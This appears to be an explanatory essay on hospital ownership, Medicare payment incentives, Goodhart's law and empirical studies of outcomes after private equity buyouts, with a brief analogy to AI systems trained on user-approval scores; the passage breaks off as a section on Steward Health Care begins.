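# Hospital Financialization, Metric-Driven Management and Quality of Care, with Lessons for AI Developers

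## How hospitals are owned, paid and measured

Hospital financialization is the growing influence of investors, debt and financial returns over how hospitals are run. Metric-driven management means directing hospital staff by numbers, such as the share of emergency patients they admit or the minutes a patient waits. The two often occur together, since an owner who wants a return needs figures to manage by, but either can exist alone. England's public hospitals, for example, have no shareholders but have worked to waiting-time targets for much of this century. Both practices raise the question of what happens to care that a financial or numerical target does not capture. Companies that train AI systems to raise a score, such as user approval, face a similar question.

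### Owners and buyouts

A public hospital belongs to a government, in the United States usually a state, county or city, which covers some or all of its losses. A nonprofit hospital is a private organisation without shareholders. It can earn a surplus, and many do, but it must keep the money for its own purposes, and in return it pays little tax. A for-profit hospital belongs to investors, who may take the surplus out. The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) lists 5,121 community hospitals, meaning ordinary hospitals open to the public, in the United States in fiscal year 2024. Of these, 58% were nonprofit, 24% for-profit and 18% public.

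Private equity is a form of for-profit ownership that accounts for a small minority of American hospitals. A private equity firm raises money from investors such as pension funds and endowments, buys companies and aims to sell them at a profit within a few years. It usually buys them through a leveraged buyout, a purchase financed mostly by debt. According to Miller's *What Happens When Private Equity Takes Over a Hospital*, from Harvard Medical School, the firm puts in a small amount of cash and borrows the rest against the hospital's own land and buildings, and the hospital must then earn enough to pay down the loan. The firm also collects management fees from its investors. Some owners raise further cash by selling the land and renting it back.

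Suppose a fund buys a hospital for $100 million, using $30 million of its investors' money and $70 million of debt at 8% interest. The hospital now owes $5.6 million a year in interest. If the fund sells the hospital for $120 million five years later, it repays the debt and keeps $50 million, so a 20% rise in the price gives the investors a 67% gain. If the hospital sells for only $80 million, they get back $10 million of their $30 million. Below $70 million, they lose their whole investment but no more, and the lenders, the staff and the town bear the rest of the loss.

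A buyer's price depends largely on recent earnings, so the fund has a stronger incentive to raise earnings just before the sale than to prevent damage that appears afterwards. The strength of this incentive depends on how soon the fund sells. *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry* (Gao, Sevilir and Kim, 2023) cites earlier research on buyouts in general, which found that firms sold only 12% of their companies within two years and that about half of the companies stayed under private equity ownership for more than six. These periods are longer than many people assume, but still short compared with the life of a hospital.

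### What a hospital earns from a patient

American hospitals are paid by private insurers and by two public programmes, Medicare and Medicaid. Medicare is a federal programme that insures people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Medicaid, which the states run partly with federal money, covers people with low incomes. In traditional Medicare the government pays hospitals directly. These payments made up about 13% of hospitals' operating revenue in 2024, according to *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Medicare's rates also affect what hospitals receive from other insurers, which rely on them when they set their own.

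Medicare pays most hospitals a fixed sum for each inpatient stay, meaning a stay for which a doctor has formally admitted the patient. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025) explains how the sum is calculated. Medicare sorts stays into 772 groups by the patient's diagnoses and treatment, gives each group a weight that reflects its expected cost, and multiplies that weight by a base rate. The base rates for 2026 are $6,753 for running costs and $524 for buildings and equipment, so a stay with a weight of 1.5 brings in about $10,900 before adjustments for local wages and other factors. A hospital that spends $9,500 on the patient keeps $1,400. If the patient recovers slowly and the cost reaches $12,500, the hospital loses $1,600. Medicare pays extra only when the cost exceeds the payment by more than $40,397, and it then covers 80% of the cost above that threshold.

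A fixed payment gives the hospital a reason to order fewer tests, provide fewer nursing hours and discharge patients earlier. The payment is the same whether the hospital cuts waste or needed care. Medicare discourages early transfers by paying less when a hospital moves a patient to another hospital, or for some diagnosis groups to a nursing facility, well before the usual length of stay. About 1,350 small rural hospitals are still paid by the older method, which covers their reasonable costs. ACHI's *Medicare Hospital Payment Models* (2026), a briefing from an Arkansas health policy centre, lists as one drawback that these hospitals have little incentive to control the cost of each patient.

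Fixed payment also gives the hospital a reason to admit patients. When someone comes to the emergency department with chest pain, the hospital may send them home, admit them as an inpatient, or keep them "under observation" in a hospital bed, sometimes overnight, while doctors decide what to do. Medicare classes observation as outpatient care and pays for each service, but it pays the whole fixed sum for an admission. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, calculated from 2012 data that Medicare paid on average $5,142 for a short inpatient stay and $1,741 for an observation stay, while patients paid $725 and $401. Yet HHS OIG found that the two kinds of stay often had the same medical reasons, and that some hospitals tended to admit patients while others tended to observe them.

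Under Medicare's two-midnight policy, inpatient payment is generally appropriate if the doctor expects the patient to need care across at least two midnights. According to HHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Remain Under Medicare's 2-Midnight Hospital Policy*, Medicare still paid almost $2.9 billion for potentially inappropriate short inpatient stays in fiscal 2014, the policy's first year. The policy remains in force (National Rural Health Association, *CY 2026 OPPS final rule summary*, 2025). Thousands of dollars can therefore depend on a doctor's honest forecast, which an outsider can hardly check. Observation is not always better for the patient either, because nights under observation do not count towards the three inpatient nights that Medicare requires before it will pay for a skilled nursing facility.

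A hospital with empty beds can make money on an extra Medicare admission even though the average one loses money. In 2024, hospitals' costs for traditional Medicare patients exceeded the payments by 12.1% of those payments, while their operating margin across all payers was 6.5%. The Medicare costs include the building, the equipment and the staff already on duty, and one more patient adds little to these. MedPAC reports that American hospitals filled only 71% of their beds that year.

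### What the quality figures count

Regulators and researchers judge hospitals mainly by death rates, readmissions (returns to hospital soon after discharge), hospital-acquired conditions (largely preventable harms such as falls and bloodstream infections) and surveys that ask patients about their stay. In fiscal 2024, the death rate among traditional Medicare's hospital patients fell by 0.2 percentage points from the previous year to 7.4%, while the readmission rate rose by 0.3 points to 15.4% and most survey scores stayed the same. MedPAC called these results mixed. Fewer deaths can lead to more readmissions, because patients who survive a stay can return.

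Both rates are "risk-adjusted", meaning that analysts estimate from patients' ages and illnesses how many deaths or returns to expect, and use this to correct for differences between hospitals' patients. The correction can only use what the hospital records, so a hospital that records more illnesses per patient will appear to treat sicker people, and the same number of deaths will look like better care. Hospitals also have a financial reason to record more illnesses, because recorded complications can move a stay into a better-paid group.

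Patient selection, which means attracting healthier or more profitable patients and avoiding or transferring others, can lower a hospital's death rate without any change in care. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 200 are frail and have a 20% chance of dying, while the other 800 have a 2.5% chance. Sixty patients die, a rate of 6%. If the hospital sends 100 of the frail patients elsewhere, 40 of the remaining 900 die, and the rate falls to 4.4%. Risk adjustment removes part of this effect, to the extent that the records capture frailty.

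The study that Miller reports found a small drop in deaths at hospitals after private equity firms bought them, but patient selection and transfers may have contributed to it. These hospitals' Medicare patients were younger and less disadvantaged than patients elsewhere, and staff transferred them to other hospitals more often. The difference in deaths disappeared within a month of discharge. Gao and colleagues, who used private insurers' claims, saw no shift towards younger or richer patients, so the extent of the selection is in dispute. Whatever its extent, a count of in-hospital deaths misses patients who die soon after moving to another hospital.

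The other measures also have weaknesses. A count of readmissions misses discharged patients who return and are kept under observation, because they are not admitted as inpatients. Counts of falls and infections depend on staff looking for them and recording them, so a careless ward can report fewer than a careful one. Surveys cover what patients notice, such as whether nurses explained things, and leave out everyone who died.

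Medicare ties part of a hospital's payment to these figures. It can reduce base payments by up to 3% for excess readmissions, it redistributes a further 2% according to a mix of quality scores, and it generally takes 1% of all inpatient payments from the quarter of hospitals with the most hospital-acquired conditions. Because this last penalty is based on rank, a hospital can improve and still pay it. The ordinary payment rules can easily outweigh these penalties. A hospital with $50 million a year in Medicare inpatient payments would lose $500,000 to the 1% penalty, but at the 2012 averages it could make up that sum by booking about 150 short stays as admissions instead of observation.

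### Why a target can draw effort away from care

In most markets a customer who gets poor quality goes elsewhere. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, Arrow (1963) explained why this check is weak in medicine. Patients cannot try a treatment first, are seriously ill too rarely to learn from experience, and know far less than the doctor about what the treatment will achieve. They cannot enforce a standard of care, so they rely on trust, which doctors earn partly by not appearing to maximise their income. Arrow wrote that "the very word, 'profit,' is a signal that denies the trust relations", and conjectured that this helped to explain why for-profit hospitals held only about 3% of American beds in 1958. He allowed that the reason might simply be that subsidies made nonprofit hospitals cheaper for patients.

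If patients cannot see the quality of care, perhaps managers can pay staff for it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when managers can measure only part of that quality. In the model, an employer offers a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured output. The worker divides limited attention between tasks, is willing to do a reasonable day's work without a bonus, and within that day does not mind how the time is split.

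A hypothetical nurse has ten hours to divide between preparing patients for discharge, which managers count, and watching for early signs that a patient is getting worse, which they do not. In this example, the value of the day is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so a ward that neglects either task completely produces no value. On a fixed wage, the manager asks for five hours of each, and the value is 25. If the hospital then pays a bonus per discharge, a nurse who responds only to pay works two extra hours and spends all twelve on discharges, which brings the value to zero. Few nurses would do that. A nurse who spends ten hours on discharges but, out of conscience, keeps two for watching patients produces a value of 20. The nurse is working two more hours than before and the discharge figures have doubled, but the patients are worse off.

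Holmstrom and Milgrom proved the extreme case as a general result: when the unmeasured task is essential and competes with the measured one for attention, the best contract of this kind is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who does not mind risk. Their broader formula shows when a bonus makes sense. Its numerator is B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂), where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ is the extent to which effort on one task makes the other harder. The best bonus shrinks, possibly to zero, when the tasks compete and C₁₂ is positive. If one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a bonus for the measured task helps both. The model concerns pay, but threatening to dismiss doctors over a metric creates much the same trade-off.

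Ownership changes the incentives of the people at the top in a similar way. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) considers a government that can run a service itself or hire a private contractor, but cannot write every aspect of quality into the contract. Whoever owns the facility decides everything the contract leaves out. Suppose a manager could make a cost cut that saves $100,000, takes $90,000 worth of benefit from patients and costs the manager $20,000 in effort. Society would be $10,000 worse off. A private owner keeps the whole saving and makes the cut. A public employee needs the government's consent, and the government counts the harm to patients. That leaves only $10,000 to bargain over, which is less than the effort costs, so the employee does not make the cut. In symbols, if effort e saves c(e) and does harm b(e), the private owner keeps cutting until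 c′(e) = 1, whereas society would prefer to stop where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1.

In the same model, private owners have a stronger incentive to make improvements. Suppose an improvement in care is worth $100,000 after running costs and takes $30,000 of effort. A private owner has to negotiate a higher price with the government and, if they split the gain equally, receives $50,000, which is more than the effort required. A public employee has less bargaining power, because the government could carry out part of the idea with somebody else. If that part is half, the employee receives only $25,000, and the improvement is not made. Hart and colleagues thought both effects were large for hospitals. They noted that fixed fees closely resemble the contract in their model, and that competition would protect patients less than it protects schoolchildren, since patients often cannot tell when a hospital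 has withheld care. They left open which form of ownership is best.

Goodhart's law describes how a measure can itself become unreliable. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The law is popularly summarised as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A low readmission rate is fair evidence that patients went home well when nobody is penalised for readmissions. Once a penalty depends on the rate, it also reflects how many returning patients the hospital has kept under observation instead of readmitting them. The nurse's manager at least had an accurate count of discharges, but here the count is wrong too, and a manager who relies on it may not notice the error.

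### The case for profit and for targets

Each of these arguments has a counterargument in favour of profit and targets. Arrow conceded that the profit motive might well make hospitals more efficient. Hart and colleagues concluded that private firms should collect rubbish, because cutting costs there does little harm to quality. Some hospital work, such as laundry, billing and purchasing, is more like rubbish collection than surgery. Gao and colleagues suggest that nonprofit hospitals, which face no scrutiny from investors, may employ more administrators than they need. If so, an owner could save money by cutting those jobs without harming patients. Supporters of private equity add that struggling hospitals need capital and management skill, but according to Miller's article, most buyouts are of hospitals that were already doing well.

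Targets can also correct neglect. Suppose that without a target the nurse spends nine hours watching patients and only one on discharges. People who are fit to leave stay in bed while new patients wait for one, and the value of the day is 9. A modest target that moves four hours to discharges raises the value to 25, and watching patients loses only time that it could spare. In this model, whether a target helps depends on whether staff were neglecting the measured task and on how hard managers push. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested remedies that keep incentives, such as checking quality more closely, or giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another. Dividing the work this way suits a ward less well than a factory, because the nurse who prepares a patient for discharge is often the one who notices that the patient should not go.

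Theory therefore cannot settle what a takeover or a target does to patients, and neither can a simple before-and-after comparison, because hospitals change for many reasons at once. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time at affected hospitals with the change at similar unaffected ones. For example, if falls per 1,000 stays rise from 4 to 6 at hospitals that a fund bought and from 4 to 5 at the others, the method attributes one extra fall per 1,000 stays to the purchase. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the purchase. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before the purchase, but not whether they would have kept matching afterward. The method also does not by itself correct for patient selection. If a new owner starts to admit healthier people, their better results will look like an effect of the purchase.

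## What happened at hospitals bought by private equity

Private equity owns a small share of American hospitals, though the figure depends on which types are counted. An analysis in *Health Affairs Scholar* (2026) put it at under 4% of short-term acute care hospitals in 2024. These are the ordinary hospitals where people stay for a few days, not psychiatric, rehabilitation or long-stay hospitals. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a watchdog group, counts every type and found around 488 owned by private equity in September 2025, according to HealthDay's *ER deaths increase after hospitals are purchased by private equity firms* (2025). *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) cites the project's earlier total of 386 for November 2023, about 9% of all private hospitals and 30% of for-profit ones.

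The two counts are compatible. Short-term acute care hospitals are a subset of the country's 5,121 community hospitals, and even 4% of all 5,121 would be only 205. So more than half of the 488 must be other types of hospitals, or hospitals that the stricter count leaves out for another reason. The project's list includes Ernest Health, which runs rehabilitation hospitals, and Oceans Healthcare, which runs psychiatric hospitals.

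Some papers use a third figure, about 11%. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites it as the share of patients discharged from nongovernmental hospitals in 2017 whose hospital had at some point been owned by private equity. It includes hospitals that the funds had already sold, above all those of the Hospital Corporation of America (HCA), a for-profit chain that private equity firms bought in 2006 and returned to the stock market in 2011. Whether a study includes HCA matters a good deal.

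### Falls and infections

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 acute care hospitals that private equity firms bought between 2010 and 2017 with 259 that they did not buy. The study matched each bought hospital with up to eight others that had the same type of ownership, teaching status and region, and a similar number of beds. It used all traditional Medicare stays at these hospitals from 2009 to 2019, about 662,000 at the bought hospitals and 4.2 million at the others. It compared up to three years before each purchase with up to three years after, leaving out the year of the purchase. Only a third of the bought hospitals had data for all three years both before and after the purchase. The model adjusted for patients' age, sex, race, other illnesses and Medicaid eligibility, and for hospital characteristics that did not change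 over time.

The study's main outcome was the number of hospital-acquired conditions on Medicare's list, which includes severe pressure sores, injuries from falls, objects left inside a patient after surgery, and infections from urinary catheters or central lines (tubes placed in a large vein). Unlike with most measures taken from billing records, owners have no financial reason to exaggerate this count, because a hospital earns nothing extra by recording these conditions and can lose money for it.

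After the purchase, hospital-acquired conditions rose by 25.4% relative to the comparison hospitals. In absolute terms, there were 4.6 extra conditions per 10,000 stays (95% confidence interval, about 2 to 7), which raised a patient's risk from about 0.18% to 0.23%. The average bought hospital had about 13,000 stays in the data. If half of them came after the purchase, the estimate amounts to about three extra conditions per hospital over as much as three years. The true number is probably higher, because the data cover only traditional Medicare patients and billing codes miss some cases.

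Falls accounted for 1.9 of the 4.6 extra conditions and central line infections for 1.5. The rise in infections is more striking because the bought hospitals placed 16% fewer central lines relative to the others. By a rough calculation from the published rates, infections rose from about 17 to about 29 per 1,000 lines. Poorer technique or too few nurses could explain this, but so could a change in which patients received lines. If doctors reserved lines for the sickest patients, infections per line would rise even if care stayed the same. Claims also fail to record some lines.

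Surgical infections doubled at the bought hospitals, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 qualifying operations, and fell from 17.5 to 12.6 at the others, but the evidence for an increase is much weaker than these rates make it look. Qualifying operations are uncommon, and the volumes in the paper imply about six infections before the purchases and eleven after them, across all 51 bought hospitals. The confidence interval for the adjusted estimate runs from a small fall to a very large rise. The bought hospitals also started well below the others, so part of the increase may have occurred because their earlier rate was low by chance.

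The mix of patients also changed a little. Medicare patients at the bought hospitals became about five weeks younger on average, relative to those at the other hospitals, and the share who also had Medicaid fell by 1.2%. Transfers to other acute care hospitals rose by 0.3 percentage points, or 12%, and by 36% among patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Stays became 3.4% shorter. Deaths in hospital fell from 3.5% to 3.2% at the bought hospitals and from 3.5% to 3.3% at the others, an adjusted difference of 0.2 percentage points, but there was no clear difference in deaths 30 days after discharge. Readmissions did not change.

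Transfers are very unlikely to explain the whole drop in hospital deaths. There were about 30 extra transfers and 20 fewer deaths per 10,000 stays, so two-thirds of the extra transferred patients would have had to be about to die. Shorter stays probably contributed, because a patient who goes to a nursing facility two days sooner may die there instead of in the hospital.

The same shifts make the result for falls and infections more convincing, because younger patients with shorter stays have less opportunity to fall or catch an infection, so the count should have gone down. However, sepsis patients at the bought hospitals had more recorded illnesses despite being younger, and Kannan and colleagues suspect that staff had started to code more thoroughly. More thorough coding could also raise the number of recorded falls, although the penalties give staff a reason not to record them. The researchers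 found no difference in trends for these conditions before the purchases, but they do not claim to have proved causation, because investors choose which hospitals to buy and may know things about them that Medicare's data do not contain.

### Deaths in emergency departments

Kannan, Bruch, Song and two colleagues then studied emergency departments and intensive care units in *Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, September 2025). They compared 49 bought hospitals with 293 matched ones, covering just over a million emergency visits and 121,000 intensive care stays at the bought hospitals. The main result, according to Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, was seven additional deaths per 10,000 emergency visits after the purchase, relative to the matched hospitals, a 13% increase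 on a baseline of 52.

It would be natural to conclude that the death rate rose from 52 to 59, but that is probably wrong. HealthDay gives the rates at the comparison hospitals, which fell from 49 to 44 per 10,000 visits, in line with the national trend. The difference-in-differences estimate sets that fall against the change at the bought hospitals:

change at bought hospitals − (44 − 49) = 7

The rate at the bought hospitals must therefore have risen by about 2, from 52 to 54. The 54 is an inference and may be slightly off, because the estimate of 7 is adjusted for differences between patients and the rates of 49 and 44 probably are not. On this arithmetic, about five of the seven deaths reflect an improvement at other hospitals that the bought hospitals did not make.

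Whether to count those five deaths depends on whether the bought hospitals would have improved without the purchase. If they would have, the estimate should include all seven deaths. If something else was holding them back, only the rise of about two is left, which could well be chance. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that before the purchase, the bought hospitals were in no greater financial distress than the others and performed no worse clinically, which makes it more plausible that they would have kept pace.

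The estimate is equivalent to one additional death for about every 1,430 emergency visits. If half of the million visits came after the purchases, that is about 350 additional deaths across 49 hospitals, or two to three per hospital per year.

The staffing gap also partly reflects missed growth. Relative to the other hospitals, the bought ones spent 18.2% less on emergency department salaries and 15.9% less on intensive care salaries per inpatient bed day. Across the whole hospital, they had 11.6% fewer full-time employees and 16.6% lower salary costs (the full figures are in Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*). But Thom, who summarised the paper for emergency doctors, reports that the bought hospitals' own staffing fell from 13.9 full-time employees per 1,000 bed days before the purchase to 13.1 after it. That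 is a cut of about 6%, roughly half the relative figure, because the comparison hospitals were hiring in the meantime. Salary costs fell by more than the number of employees, so the bought hospitals spent about 6% less per employee relative to the others, through lower pay or a cheaper mix of staff.

Comparing the bought hospitals with others can also make an increase look smaller. Thom reports that the share of emergency patients the bought hospitals transferred elsewhere rose from 2.7% to 3.7%, an increase of more than a third. Relative to the other hospitals, however, transfers rose by only 4.2%, according to JUCM, a journal for urgent care doctors. Other hospitals must have been transferring more patients too, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed nearly all of the increase to the new owners.

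Deaths in intensive care did not differ significantly between the two groups. (According to Thom's summary they rose, but Fierce Healthcare's account of the paper contradicts this.) The lack of a significant difference fits poorly with the paper's favoured explanation, that staffing cuts caused deaths, because intensive care lost almost as much salary spending as the emergency department. One possible reason is that the bought hospitals sent more of their intensive care patients elsewhere. HealthDay reports that transfers from intensive care rose by 10%, that stays there became nearly 5% shorter, and that transferred patients tended to be sicker. Some deaths that staffing cuts caused may therefore have happened in other hospitals.

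The paper also suggests that hospitals with fewer staffed intensive care beds keep critically ill patients waiting in the emergency department. If so, a few of the additional emergency deaths may be patients who would otherwise have died as inpatients. JUCM reports no significant change in deaths among inpatients outside the emergency department, which counts against a large shift, but a small one is hard to exclude because in 2023 Kannan and colleagues found slightly fewer inpatient deaths. The two papers share authors, a data source, a study period and probably most of their hospitals, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

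### What patients reported

Anjali Bhatla, Rishi Wadhera and colleagues studied patients' ratings of their care in a paper in *JAMA* in January 2025. BIDMC's *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025), a summary from Wadhera's hospital in Boston, reports that the gap in ratings between the bought hospitals and others widened with each year after the purchase. The bought hospitals also scored worse on how quickly staff responded to patients. The team concluded that the effects of profit-driven changes may accumulate over time.

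These results are also relative to other hospitals, so a bought hospital could fall behind on ratings just because others improved. The result for staff responsiveness is still informative, because the American patient survey asks whether patients got help soon enough after pressing the call button and when they needed the toilet. Patients who wait too long may get up alone and fall, which would connect the ratings to the extra falls in Medicare's records, though neither team tested that link.

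### Temporary and lasting job cuts

Gao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion and followed hospitals for longer than anyone else discussed here. They started from 281 deals between 2001 and 2018 in which private equity firms or other for-profit companies took over 610 hospitals. They compared the four years before each deal with the first four years after it and with years five to eight.

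Total employment at the hospitals that private equity firms bought fell by 6% and stayed near that lower level. The number of nurses, pharmacists and doctors dropped in the first four years but returned to its earlier level by the end of the eighth. Administrative employment fell by 17% and then settled at 20% below its earlier level. At hospitals that had been nonprofit, the long-term cut in administrators was 33%. Hourly pay fell by about 7% for administrators and barely changed for clinical staff.

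The paper used changes in state rules to check whether the buyers had caused these changes. Many American states restrict companies without a medical licence from employing doctors, and enforcement has varied over time. After a state relaxed its rules, private equity firms became more likely to buy hospitals there, and the number of hospital administrators in the state fell by more than 9% while clinical staff hardly changed. This makes it less likely that investors had picked hospitals that were already cutting office jobs, though the paper acknowledges that it does not settle the matter.

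Patient satisfaction fell on many measures. Deaths and readmissions after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia did not rise. Inpatient prices did not rise either, except for colonoscopy. The acquired hospitals did not close more often than similar ones, but the deals studied end in 2018, before the Steward and Prospect chains went bankrupt.

Gao and colleagues infer that the quality of care did not deteriorate, but their data support a narrower conclusion. They looked at deaths and readmissions for three conditions and did not count falls or infections, where Kannan and colleagues found harm. The two papers largely agree where they measured similar things. Kannan and colleagues also found no change in readmissions and no clear change in deaths by 30 days after discharge.

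The two papers' staffing results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Kannan and colleagues counted extra falls and infections during the period when Gao and colleagues found fewer nurses and doctors. Harm could well be concentrated in that period and fade as clinical staff return, although a later recovery would not help the patients treated earlier. Harm could also persist, since neither paper rules this out by counting falls in years five to eight.

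Cuts to administrative staff cannot be the whole reason patient satisfaction fell. Gao and colleagues suggest that patients may have noticed the loss of these staff, but they also report that satisfaction fell by a similar amount at hospitals bought by other for-profit companies, which cut clinical staff but not administrative staff.

### Fewer deaths after heart attacks

Cerullo and colleagues found a clear benefit for one group, heart attack patients. They studied 21 million hospital episodes from 2001 to 2018 among people aged 66 and over in traditional Medicare who came in through the emergency department with a heart attack, stroke, heart failure, chronic lung disease or pneumonia. Private equity firms had bought 257 of the 3,559 hospitals between 2003 and 2015. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 1.4 percentage points more at the bought hospitals than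 elsewhere (confidence interval 0.6 to 2.3). That is one death avoided for about every 71 heart attack patients, a large effect by the standards of hospital care.

Deaths did not differ for the other four conditions, and readmissions and spending did not differ for any of the five. Testing six outcomes for each of five conditions can be expected to produce one or two significant results by chance, but the heart attack finding remained significant after correction for this.

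More than half of the 257 hospitals belonged to HCA. In a separate analysis of HCA, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack also fell, by 1.4 percentage points. At the remaining hospitals the estimate was a fall of 1.1 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 2.7 to a rise of 0.5. The best guess for these hospitals is still a benefit, though the data are too thin to rule out no effect or some harm. This is a better reading than the summary people sometimes give, that there was no benefit outside HCA. HCA is also unusual because it was already a for-profit chain before the buyout, so the deal changed its debt and shareholders but not its for-profit status.

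A shift toward healthier patients could also explain this result, as Kannan and colleagues point out. Cerullo and colleagues found that the age and recorded illnesses of heart attack patients stayed the same relative to other hospitals, and that adjusting for the county where each patient lived did not change the estimate. Patients could still have differed in ways that Medicare's records miss.

If the improvement was real, investment in cardiac care is a plausible explanation. A new owner could save heart attack patients by adding a catheterisation laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked arteries, while cutting staff elsewhere. Heart procedures pay well in the United States, so owners have a reason to invest in them.

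The heart attack result is a larger effect on a smaller group of patients than the emergency department result, so both can be true. With a drop of 1.4 percentage points, a hospital that treats 50 of these heart attack patients a year would avoid 0.7 deaths. With an increase of seven deaths per 10,000 visits, a hospital with 3,500 Medicare emergency visits a year, roughly the average for the bought hospitals in the *Annals* paper, would have about 2.5 additional deaths. The estimates come from different sets of hospitals, so subtracting one from the other would not give a net effect.

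### Births and primary care

After a purchase, a hospital can also treat fewer of the patients who bring in the least money. Jiao examined about a million births covered by Medicaid at 66 hospitals that private equity firms bought between 2014 and 2018 and at 290 matched hospitals. On average, Medicaid pays hospitals 42% of what private insurers pay for a birth. After the purchases, the bought hospitals' share of their region's Medicaid births fell by 1.3 percentage points from a baseline of about 11%, a drop of roughly one-eighth. The estimated drop was larger in states where Medicaid pays less relative to private insurers (1.9 points, compared with 0.8 in other states), though neither estimate is statistically significant on its own.

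The women who no longer gave birth at these hospitals went elsewhere, which could be good or bad for them depending on how far they had to travel and how good the care was there. Jiao had only Medicaid data and so could not tell whether the hospitals were avoiding Medicaid patients or reducing maternity care for everyone. Maternity units often lose money, which gives an owner a reason to do either.

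Among the women who did give birth at the bought hospitals, Jiao found no significant change in length of stay, number of procedures, caesareans among low-risk mothers or severe complications. The estimate for length of stay is fairly precise and rules out a cut of more than about 6%. The estimate for severe complications is much less precise. The baseline was 1.4 per 1,000 births and the interval ran from about 4.8 fewer to 4.7 more, so complications could have disappeared or become four times as common. That result is too uncertain to be evidence of safety, and the fall in Medicaid births is the study's more useful finding.

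Private equity firms have also bought doctors' practices, where the early evidence on outcomes is close to neutral. In *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026) followed about 24,400 Medicare patients whose primary care doctors worked in practices that private equity firms bought between 2016 and 2022. Over the next year and a half, hospital admissions did not change meaningfully relative to matched patients, and emergency visits fell by 1.4%. This is weak evidence about hospitals, because clinics have no night shifts to cut or patients to transfer.

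### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the designs stand side by side.

| Study | Hospitals bought | Years followed after purchase | Outcomes for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | 51, from 2010 to 2017 | Up to 3 | Falls, infections, deaths, transfers |
| *Annals* paper, 2025 | 49, from 2010 to 2017 | Up to 3 | Deaths and transfers in emergency and intensive care |
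| Gao and colleagues | Deals from 2001 to 2018 | Up to 8 | Satisfaction; deaths and readmissions for three conditions |
| Cerullo and colleagues | 257, from 2003 to 2015, over half HCA | 3 | Deaths and readmissions for five conditions |
| Jiao | 66, from 2014 to 2018 | Up to 4 | Medicaid births, caesareans, complications |

The studies' choices of deals differ most in whether they include HCA. Kannan and colleagues left it out because Medicare's data on hospital-acquired conditions begin three years after the buyout, and because they consider it unrepresentative of private equity purchases. Jiao left it out for lack of early data. Their results therefore describe the many smaller deals of the 2010s, while the heart attack result mainly describes HCA's very large 2006 buyout. The smaller deals are better evidence of what a typical buyout does, but there is reason to include HCA when asking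 what happened to the typical patient in a hospital with private equity owners.

Gao and colleagues argue that restructuring takes years and that short studies capture only the disruption. But the gap in patient ratings grew with each year that Bhatla and Wadhera's team observed. Longer studies have a different weakness, because the hospital may have a new owner by year six or seven. Kannan and Song (2025), in *Financial Health After Private Equity Hospitals Are Sold*, note that many first private equity owners have recently sold their hospitals to another private equity firm or to a corporate owner. A recovery in years five to eight may therefore be partly due to a later buyer.

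A shift towards healthier patients could explain the heart attack result and hide harm elsewhere, but it could not explain the increases in falls, infections and emergency department deaths. Those increases could instead reflect a shift towards sicker patients. When a hospital's reputation suffers, people who can choose may start going elsewhere, and those who remain may be sicker in ways that the records miss. Fierce Healthcare reports no clear change in the observable characteristics of emergency patients at the bought hospitals, which is reassuring but does not rule out unrecorded differences.

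Researchers disagree about how to interpret these findings. In the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, La Forgia and McDevitt, who also co-authored the heart attack study, objected that flawed reasoning and cherry-picked findings about private equity might misinform the public. Bruch, Kannan and Song (2025), in *Response to "How Should We Assess Quality of Health Care Services"*, replied that they shared the concern in principle but that the article was itself an example of the practices it criticised. Each side has published the result that the other considers unrepresentative, so it helps to check which hospitals and outcomes a summary leaves out.

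Most of these studies did not compare private equity with other kinds of buyer, a limitation the *Annals* paper acknowledges. A hospital may go through a few bad years after a takeover by any company. Gao and colleagues made this comparison and found that hospitals bought by other for-profit companies lost clinical staff in both the short and the long run, and had a 16% chance of closing within eight years. Some of the harm that the other studies attribute to private equity may therefore come from for-profit takeovers in general.

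## Steward Health Care: debt, sold land and missing supplies

The private equity firm Cerberus Capital Management built the hospital chain Steward Health Care out of a struggling Catholic nonprofit in Boston. Steward went bankrupt in May 2024 with 31 hospitals. Studies of private equity purchases mostly measure average results for patients and show little about where the money went. Steward's money is easier to follow because the company had to explain its finances to a bankruptcy court.

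### Six Catholic hospitals become 36

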